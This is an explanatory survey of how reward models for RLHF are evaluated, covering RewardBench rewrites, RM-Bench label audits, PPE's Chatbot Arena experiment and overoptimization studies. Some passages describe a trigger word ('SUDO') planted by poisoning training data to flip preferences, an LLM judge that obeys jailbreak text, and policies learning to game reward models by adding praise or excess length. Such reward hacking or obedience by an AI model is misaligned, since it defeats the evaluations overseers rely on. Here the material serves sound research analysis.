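The format swap tests whether reward models identify the correct mathematics solutions on RewardBench by their layout. Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats lowered the Skywork reward model's score by 22 points but barely changed InternLM2-20B-Reward's, so only some models depend on this cue.

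Jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, also affected some models far more than others. Self-taught-evaluator-70B, an LLM judge, dropped the most, from 91% to 8% on the prompt in the table. A judge would score this low if it obeyed the jailbreak text instead of evaluating it. Real users do send jailbreak prompts, and a safety score measured on plain requests does not show how a model handles them.

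Rewrites also changed how the models ranked. The scalar reward model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites. However, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, a model from the top of the leaderboard, scored only 71 to 82% on most of the original pairs, so the test setup may not have suited it.

Some of the rewrites are extreme. Ordinary users don't mark correct code as bad, and a reader could reasonably take such a comment as part of the answer. The paraphrases are more realistic, but another language model, Llama-3-70B, wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. A paraphrase can obscure the detail that made an answer better, so some of the lost 8 to 16 points may come from changed meaning.

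Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. With s as the target score and y′ as a paraphrase of answer y to prompt x, the loss is

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where r is the model's score and α, set to 10, determines how strongly training penalizes differences between the two versions. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way.

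| RewardBench section | Usual training, original → rewritten | Paraphrase training, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in every section, even though most of the rewrites were not paraphrases. But in Safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the rewritten pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained no dedicated safety examples.

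The more robust model scored lower on all four sections of the original RewardBench. But when both models picked the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge preferred the robust model's picks in up to 59% of comparisons. The model with lower pairwise accuracy therefore gave better downstream results, though the judge was the same Llama-3-70B that had written the paraphrases.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. It defines instability as a reversal of the model's preference after a change that would not reverse a person's. One of its methods for causing a reversal finds the words that most influence the score, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats until the preference flips. Another adds a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one. A third poisons the training data with a trigger word, so that adding "SUDO" to a prompt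 reverses the model's choice.

The paper traces the reversals to internal features that help on ordinary text but shift sharply after small changes. It isolates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing the unstable features, or learning a correction from them, substantially reduced wrong preferences on harmlessness and factual accuracy without retraining the reward model.

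A search that continues until the preference flips can show that a weak point exists, but not how often a user would encounter it. The added warnings may also change an answer's meaning. In one case the better answer correctly gives 2 August 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, then adds that the response may be harmful or misleading. A person might well mark that answer down. The risk is more serious during training, because PPO also searches for whatever raises the score, and a policy could learn to add such praise to its answers.

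### When the detailed answer really is better

RM-Bench's hard comparisons are labeled on the assumption that a short correct answer is better than a detailed one with an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that this assumption often fails in chat. Its audit, which looks for labels that stronger models tend to reject, flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons, compared with 15% of the easy ones and 13% of the normal ones.

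The concise version causes the problem. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labeled correct is a single sentence that restates the task without any code, while the one labeled wrong includes a working program. Another prompt asks how to make escargot, and a one-sentence summary is labeled better than a full recipe with quantities and baking time. Land and Bikel list 27 comparisons, from several test sets, on which every general chat model they tested disagreed with the label. Fifteen of these are hard chat comparisons from RM-Bench, and Land and Bikel judged all fifteen labels to be wrong.

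The flaw could explain much of why chat scores are so low on hard comparisons. If all the flagged labels are wrong and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with every one of them, its true accuracy would be 34 + 32 = 66% instead of 34%. Even this best case is well below the model's 80% on normal comparisons. Eurus-RM-7B would rise from 17% to 49% at best. The bias towards elaborate answers therefore remains, but the published scores exaggerate it. The calculation is rough, because the published chat scores fit a set of 183 prompts and the audited version seems to have had 129.

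The audit may overstate the number of wrong labels. If strong models all favor detailed answers, they will reject the labels on the comparisons designed to reveal that bias. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their models may share biases. But they read the most strongly flagged comparisons by hand, and a "program" without any code is a clear mistake. They flagged only 5 to 6% of safety comparisons at any level of difficulty, so the hard safety scores are more trustworthy than the hard chat scores.

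### Users who want different styles

Even with perfect labels, RM-Bench would treat style as a distraction, although for many users it is part of what makes an answer good. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes the right style depend on the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then wrote, for each answer, a prompt that only that answer suits. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a short, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Two paraphrases of every prompt test whether the ranking of the answers stays the same when the wording changes.

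With this design, a scorer gains nothing by always preferring the same style. One that always ranks the longest answer first would be right for one prompt in four, and its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, because each answer is the correct one in turn. Of the 24 reward models tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. No model put the right answer first on more than 49.27% of sets. The best models had clearly learned to take the requested style into account, but they still failed on about half of the sets.

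The Skywork model scored 73.1% on RMGAP's chat pairs and 73.2% on its safety pairs. The safety pairs measure whether a reward model matches style on sensitive subjects, because Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts and removed answers with standard refusal phrases, so a model that preferred harmful answers could still score well on them.

The prompts in RMGAP state the style the user wants, which real users seldom do. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses preferences that are specific to one person and do not appear in the question. Its questions on art, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset that also lists what each user hoped to find in an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human annotators rated the 2,830 pairs from 1 to 5. For meeting the user's wishes, the answers that cover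 the points averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and those that avoid them averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

Gemini 3 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. InternLM2-7B-Reward was the best scalar reward model, with accuracies of 66.0 to 75.0%. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote all the answers.

Ma and colleagues describe these results as a failure to capture personal preferences, but in the main test the models were given only the question and the answers, because adding the user's history made the scores worse. Without information about the user, a model can only score answers by what a typical user would want. Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores by an overlap between personal and general preferences. General quality may also have helped, since the annotators rated the chosen answers 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the rejected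 ones 4.3 to 4.6. The 75.94% therefore mostly measures how well general judgment works when individual tastes differ, and a low score may reflect missing information as much as a poor reward model.

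## Preference Proxy Evaluations and the votes of Chatbot Arena users

The RMB, RM-Bench and MRMBench papers all checked their scores against the quality of a policy's answers, but they graded those answers with automatic tests or LLM judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduces the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) used human votes instead. They trained the same chat model with nine different reward models, put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 blind votes over six days in September 2024. They then looked for the test scores that best predicted the votes.

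### One chat model, nine reward models

The experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues gathered 8,000 prompts. They took 7,000 from Chatbot Arena, after removing duplicates, personal information and unsafe prompts. They took another 500 each from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, 128,000 in all.

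Each reward model scored the same 16 answers to a prompt, and its top-scoring answer became the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, the researchers drew one rank at random for each prompt and took the answer that each reward model had placed at that rank. If the rank was 11, every reward model's pair consisted of the answers it had ranked first and eleventh. The nine training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models had ordered the same answers. The researchers then used DPO to train a fresh copy of the chat model on each set, with the same settings.

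Chatbot Arena matched the nine trained models against one another and against three unmodified Llama models. Users saw the models' names only after voting. About 6,100 people took part, and each model appeared in about 2,030 comparisons. The Arena score is a Bradley-Terry score on the scale used for chess ratings, on which a model that leads by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

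The last column of the table gives the scores after a statistical correction for the length and formatting of the answers.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score | 95% interval | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | 1229 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1201 |
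| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 1185 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 1170 |
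| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 1152 | 1143–1162 | 1152 |

Training with Athene-RM-70B raised the chat model's score by 38 points, closing three quarters of the gap to a Llama model almost nine times its size. A model with a 38-point lead wins about 55% of direct comparisons. Three other reward models also produced chat models with intervals entirely above the starting model's. The 11-point gain from training with ArmoRM could be due to chance.

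The remaining four chat models scored 2 to 6 points below the untrained one. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the votes do not show that training made the chat model worse. A reward model can still do well on public tests without bringing a visible improvement, since one of the four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average on RM-Bench.

A reward model's size was a poor predictor of its rank. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest, came last. InternLM2-7B-Reward finished 31 points ahead of the larger InternLM2-20B-Reward, and their intervals do not come close to overlapping.

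The intervals account only for random variation in the votes. Frick and colleagues trained one chat model per reward model, and a second training run with the same reward model might have produced a score several points higher or lower. Small differences in the table are therefore even less certain than the intervals show.

### Human votes and checkable answers

One of PPE's two test sets consists of 16,038 preference pairs from earlier Chatbot Arena votes on the answers of 20 chat models. Slightly more than half of the prompts are in English, and the rest are in over 120 other languages. Each label records one user's choice, so disagreement between people limits accuracy here as it does on HH-RLHF. Several LLM judges combined had the highest accuracy, 68.6%, and the nine reward models scored between 56.6% and 66.6%. The length-only scorer's 59.8% is its accuracy on this whole set, although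 Frick and colleagues labeled it in their announcement as a result on hard prompts, for which the paper lists 59.7%.

The other test set is based on correctness instead of votes. It has 2,555 prompts from five public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, Python programming and following exact instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from small chat models, and a program checks which are correct. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) reports that Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since these would do little to distinguish reward models.

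With 32 answers per prompt, PPE can also measure best-of-N directly. It records how often the answer that a reward model scores highest is correct as the number of answers grows. A good reward model should do better with more answers to choose from. When InternLM2-7B-Reward picked from answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its success rate, averaged over the five tests, peaked at 56.5% and then fell to 46.2% with all 32 answers. This is overoptimization on a small scale, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

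PPE uses 12 metrics, seven for the votes and five for correctness. The finest-grained vote metric is pairwise accuracy, which compares the reward model's choice with the user's on each vote. The coarsest are the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations, which compare a ranking of the 20 chat models based on the reward model's choices with one based on the users' choices.

### The scores that predicted the votes

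Among the metrics based on votes, pairwise accuracy best predicted the Arena scores, and the rank correlations had almost no predictive value. Correctness scores generally predicted the votes less well, and mathematics was the most predictive single subject. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the quality of the trained models.

The table shows four of the measures, with the three accuracy columns in percent. "Weakest category" is the lowest accuracy on any of six overlapping groups of votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs with similar answers. The bottom two rows follow from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

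| Reward model | Arena score | Accuracy on all votes | Weakest category | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 0.93 | 79 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 0.91 | 71 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 0.76 | 73 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 0.69 | 68 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 0.89 | 71 |
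| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 0.88 | 70 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 55.8 | 0.95 | 63 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 0.76 | 70 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 0.86 | 65 |
| **Correlation with Arena score** | | 0.71 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| **Same, without the Athene models** | | 0.28 | 0.48 | −0.62 | 0.58 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model in PPE, matching the fewest votes, but its rank correlation was high because it put the 20 chat models in nearly the same order as the users did. Each chat model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so mistakes on single pairs largely cancel out unless they favour a particular chat model.

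That skill is useful for ranking chat models but not for training one. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it measures how well a reward model judges single pairs, which is what training requires. Another reason may be that all 16 answers to a training prompt came from the same chat model, so a reward model that had only learned to recognise the answers of strong chat models would have had no basis for ranking them.

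Even choosing by accuracy could lead a developer to the wrong reward model. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched fewer votes than the length-only scorer and was 3 points less accurate than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but the chat model trained with it finished 24 points ahead of the one trained with the Skywork model. OffsetBias did better on the correctness set, where its 64% average was the second highest of the nine, behind Athene-RM-70B.

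Nine reward models are also very few for estimating a correlation, and the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also plotted 74 correlations, 49 for the votes and 25 for correctness. Even if none of the measures were related to the Arena scores, we would expect about one of the 74 to reach 0.77 or −0.77 by chance. The claim that accuracy predicts better than rank correlation is safer than the figure of 0.77, because the gap between the two measures is large and has a plausible explanation.

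### Why the weakest category may matter most

Frick and colleagues then asked whether a reward model's average over the six categories was the best summary of its accuracy. They put the categories on a common scale and tried other summaries, ranging from each model's lowest category score to its highest. Summaries near the low end of that range predicted the votes best, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. The raw percentages give a similar result, with correlations of 0.79 for the lowest category score and 0.71 for the average.

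Each of the nine reward models scored lowest on either mathematics or pairs with similar answers. Neither category does as well alone, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.70, so the result is not simply due to one category being a better test than the others.

As with helpfulness and safety, a reward model's average accuracy can hide a category in which it scores the worse answer higher more than half the time. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write worse answers in that category.

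Training also makes a reward model's weak spot worse than the test score suggests. The chosen answer is the highest-scoring of 16, so if the model scores some kind of mistake too highly, answers with that mistake tend to rank highest. Frick and colleagues reason that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. PPO can exploit it further, but in their experiment the answers were fixed before training began, so any damage could only have come from selecting bad examples.

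None of the nine reward models fell below 50% in any of the six categories, and the gaps between categories were small. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had one of the widest ranges, from 57.7% on similar answers to 61.9% on instruction following. That 4-point gap probably doesn't explain why the model ranked last. The correlations for the lowest category and the average also come from the same nine models, and they are too close to tell apart statistically. The finding is a good reason to look at every category before choosing a reward model, but it is weak evidence that the minimum should replace the average.

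### The makers of the Athene models

The two reward models at the top of the table come from Nexusflow, an AI company whose Hugging Face page lists both. The documentation of the company's chat model, *Athene-Llama3-70B*, lists four of PPE's nine authors as developers: Evan Frick, Tianle Li, Jiantao Jiao and Banghua Zhu (Frick, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In a news report for TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) describes Zhu and Jiao as co-founders of the company. According to his curriculum vitae, Li joined Nexusflow as a research engineer in May 2024 while also leading research on Chatbot Arena.

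This overlap could hardly have influenced the votes, because users did not know which model they were judging. A more serious concern, raised by Zhilin Wang, is that the Athene reward models' training data may resemble PPE's test data. Wang also has an interest, as first author of the paper that Frick and colleagues cite for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which came last. But the concern is reasonable. Nexusflow presents its chat model's high score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic stand-in for Chatbot Arena, as its main result, so the company was clearly trying to please Arena users.

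If the Athene reward models had learned that taste, they would do well both on PPE's votes and in the final experiment. That would help anyone who wants to please the same users, but it would also inflate the correlation between accuracy on the votes and the Arena score. Without the Athene models, that correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28. The correlation for accuracy on MATH holds up better, at 0.58, perhaps because MATH's labels do not depend on anyone's taste. With seven reward models, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither figure is strong evidence.

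The shared source of data is a problem even apart from Athene. PPE's votes, seven eighths of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Touvron and colleagues had the same advantage when they tested Llama 2's reward models on pairs from their own annotators. A developer whose users are children or lawyers cannot assume that PPE would predict those users' preferences equally well.

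### Style, DPO and other limits

An answer's length and formatting influence how Chatbot Arena's users vote. When LMArena, which runs the site, controlled for both, its ranking of chat models changed. In this experiment, the same correction made little difference. Athene-RM-70B's gain over the starting model shrank from 38 points to 32, and the same four chat models remained at the bottom. The correlations for accuracy on the votes fell slightly, while those for correctness did not change.

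Nemotron-4-340B-Reward seems to favor long answers the least. On pairs where the user had preferred the shorter answer, it agreed with 62.7% of the votes, more than any other reward model or LLM judge in PPE. Athene-RM-70B agreed with 55.8%. Nemotron's chat model came last, but probably not mainly because its answers were shorter than users like, since it was still 7 points below the starting model after the correction. The correction does not cover tone or confidence, which could also win votes for a wrong answer.

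All nine chat models started from the same policy, which Meta had already trained extensively for chat. Any of the nine reward models might have improved a weaker starting model, but improving a stronger one might have required a better reward model than any of them.

Frick and colleagues also warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model than DPO does. Later results suggest this caution was justified. In one group of PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* (2025), nine reward models differed by up to 4 points in accuracy on PPE's votes, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the link between existing benchmarks and trained policies as weak.

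PPE may also be easy to train for. Its correctness prompts come from public tests, so Zhilin Wang suspects that a developer could raise a reward model's score by training it on checked answers to the same tests. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage and note that they can collect new votes at any time.

### RewardBench and the missing safety outcome

Frick and colleagues also correlated RewardBench's scores with the Arena scores, and they describe their own result of 0.77 as a significant improvement on previous work. The comparison puts RewardBench at a disadvantage because they picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, expecting these models to be the hardest to tell apart. When all the models do well on a test, the differences between their scores are small and owe more to chance, which lowers the test's correlation with other measures. RewardBench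 might still distinguish these nine from much worse reward models, but the experiment included none.

The votes are the wrong measure for judging RewardBench's Safety section. Frick and colleagues had removed unsafe prompts from the training data, so a reward model's judgment of harmful requests had almost no way to affect the chat model. The votes also measured only which answer users liked better. A user who asks for something harmful and gets a refusal may well vote for the model that complied, and a reward model that taught refusal would then lose points. The correlation between Safety scores and the votes, whether low or high, therefore can't establish whether the section measures safety.

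Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, three of the four reward models that brought no improvement, were among those that did very well on harmful requests in RM-Bench. Frick and colleagues did not test whether any of the nine chat models had changed in how often they answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

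## Simulated-judge experiments on why equal accuracy gives unequal results

Frick and colleagues' experiment with human voters covered too few reward models to explain why some with similar accuracy gave different results. Simulation makes such experiments much cheaper. Researchers choose one reward model, the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the truth. They use it instead of human annotators to label preference pairs, then train other reward models, called proxies, on those labels. Next, they optimize a policy against a proxy and score the policy's answers with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, the researchers can track true quality, as the simulation defines it, throughout training.

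### How the gold score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this method to measure overoptimization. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, marking the answer it scored higher as the better one in every pair. Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N in some experiments and PPO in others. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell.

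They describe these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The gain in gold score is then approximately

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- d(α − β ln d) for PPO.

The constants α and β differ between proxies and between the two methods. A larger α makes the gain rise faster, and a larger β makes it fall earlier and more steeply. For example, with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N gives a gain of 0.90 when choosing from 16 answers and a peak gain of 1.00 with about 150. With 10,000 answers the gain drops to 0.81, so the extra computing power makes the result worse than with 16.

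Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In the PPO runs, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

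Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of data quantity more closely, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-N. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of pairs. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Their theory also predicts that once the policy's KL divergence is well above ln M, more optimization adds little or does harm. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because for the smallest proxy the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and ln M explained 99.0%.

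Gao and colleagues expected two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs to withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Later experiments measured accuracy instead of loss and found large differences between equally accurate proxies.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Any of the ten can serve as the gold model for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of gold model and proxy. Accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that the two models put in the same order. To measure the outcome, Wen and colleagues optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, and computed

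outcome = gain in gold score with the proxy / gain in gold score with the gold model.

If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score by 2 and optimizing against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the outcome is 0.75. A negative outcome means the proxy made the policy worse.

The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N, with 1,280 answers per prompt, and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict outcomes, but outcomes varied widely among proxies with nearly the same accuracy, and the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues measured this with mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking one of the nine proxies at random.

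They attribute the weaker correlation for PPO to its more aggressive optimization, whereas best-of-N stays close to the original policy. But the 90 combinations involve only ten reward models, so the estimates are imprecise. In a separate test of KL penalties with the same reward models, the correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. That difference is almost as large as the one between PPO and best-of-N. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67, but the most accurate proxy then produced the best policy less often.

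The next table shows how well accuracy on one category of RewardBench prompts predicted PPO outcomes on another, again as rank correlations.

| PPO outcome on | Accuracy on Chat | Accuracy on Chat Hard | Accuracy on code | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.349 | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.192 | 0.611 |
| Chat Hard | 0.314 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.202 | 0.576 |
| Code | 0.384 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.459 |
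| Mathematics | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.238 | 0.145 | 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.359 | 0.521 | 0.442 | 0.332 | 0.533 |

With PPO, accuracy on Safety prompts predicted Chat outcomes better than accuracy on Chat prompts did (0.611 against 0.349). Safety accuracy was also the best predictor for every other category except code. With best-of-N, accuracy in a category was more often the best predictor of outcomes in that same category, as it was for code (0.717) and mathematics (0.610). However, accuracy on Chat Hard and Safety still predicted Chat outcomes better than Chat accuracy did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because it trains one policy on all of them.

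The table shows that a Chat score can be a poor guide to chat quality after PPO, but not that teaching a reward model about safety improves chat. "Accuracy on Safety" here means agreement with a gold model on the Safety prompts, whether or not the gold model prefers the right refusals. The ten reward models differ only in how many labels were wrong, which affects every category at once, so the best predictor may be the category that measures this general damage most precisely. RewardBench has fewer pairs for Chat than for Safety, and the Chat correlations varied more when Wen and colleagues repeated the test with newly sampled answers.

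### More answers per prompt

A test with five answers to each prompt gives ten comparisons per prompt instead of one. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, this raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are small, but the variation between resampled test sets also fell by more than half.

Those five-answer tests contained more answers in total. With the total held constant, adding answers per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test grew. The case for extra answers weakens further when annotation work is counted, because ranking five answers takes several human comparisons. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons, extra answers helped somewhat for best-of-N and made no clear difference for PPO.

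The quality of the answers also mattered. Best-of-N outcomes were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor answer, and PPO outcomes from pairs of a very good and a middling answer. PPO moves the policy towards answers with high gold scores, so a proxy has to rank those correctly too.

### What random errors would predict

Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise. Choosing answers by the proxy's score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Wen and colleagues work out what accuracy would imply if both parts follow a normal distribution, and their equations reduce to

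real share of the gain = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5)).

At 75% accuracy, half of any rise in the proxy's score would be a real improvement. At 67% accuracy it would be a quarter, and at 90% about nine tenths. Under this model, two proxies with equal accuracy would do equally well, and the gold score would never fall.

The experiments contradict both predictions. With one of Wen and colleagues' reward models as the gold model, gold scores barely fell as best-of-N searched through more answers. With another, they fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Some of the errors must therefore be systematic. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which the longer answer is always better. A proxy trained on such data may reward length without limit, and a policy optimized against it will keep lengthening its answers well past the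 point where length helps. A test set of ordinary answers contains none that long, so measuring accuracy on it cannot reveal the problem.

### Reward variance

A reward model can also fail without making any ranking errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances by reward variance, the average of (r − mean r)² over the answers the policy is likely to write, where r is an answer's score.

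PPO belongs to a family of methods called policy gradient, which make answers with above-average scores more likely. A policy computes the probability p of each answer from an internal number called a logit. In the simplest mathematical model of this training, each logit changes at the rate

p × (r − mean r).

In one example, three answers are equally likely (p = 1/3 each). Reward model A ranks all three correctly but gives them almost the same score. Reward model B gives the best answer a far higher score but ranks the other two in the wrong order.

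| Answer | Score from A | Change under A | Score from B | Change under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.51 | +0.0033 | 1 | +0.2111 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.1222 |
| Worst | 0.49 | −0.0033 | 0.1 | −0.0889 |

A is 100% accurate and B is 67% accurate, but B pushes the best answer up about 63 times faster. B's mistake does some harm, because it pushes the middle answer down harder than the worst one. If the true qualities of the answers are 1, 0.5 and 0, average quality still initially rises 45 times faster under B.

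Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train the policy quickly and others arbitrarily slowly.

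The main experiment used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold model and trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The five proxy reward models differed in how many of their training pairs contained the policy's own answers. The rest of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

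| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

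The squeezed model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself did. But with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy, and Razin and colleagues warn that it can then fall. High variance makes training fast, but accuracy still affects how far the policy can improve.

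After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, and with six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the six was built to be perfectly accurate but slow to train with, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. The negative correlation is therefore not a reason to prefer an inaccurate reward model.

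### What normalization changes

Doubling every score quadruples the reward variance without changing how the model ranks responses, so variances are comparable only between models with the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled all their reward models for this reason. In the example of A and B, dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would shrink B's lead from 63 times to 1.15 times, so almost all of the lead came from the scale.

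However, a reward model uses one scale for all prompts, so rescaling all its scores does not fix small differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to one question 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, and three answers to another −0.99, −1.00 and −1.01. The standard deviation of all six scores is already about 1, so normalizing them changes almost nothing. The scores for each question still barely differ, and the policy learns slowly from both questions.

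A developer could instead rescale the scores for each prompt separately, as the usual form of the training method GRPO does. That enlarges the gaps between answers' scores, whether those gaps reflect quality or noise. Razin and colleagues object to multiplying all scores by a constant for a similar reason. Training estimates each update from a limited sample of answers, so if the true signal is weak, a larger scale mostly amplifies the sampling noise. Multiplying by a constant did not change their results in preliminary experiments.

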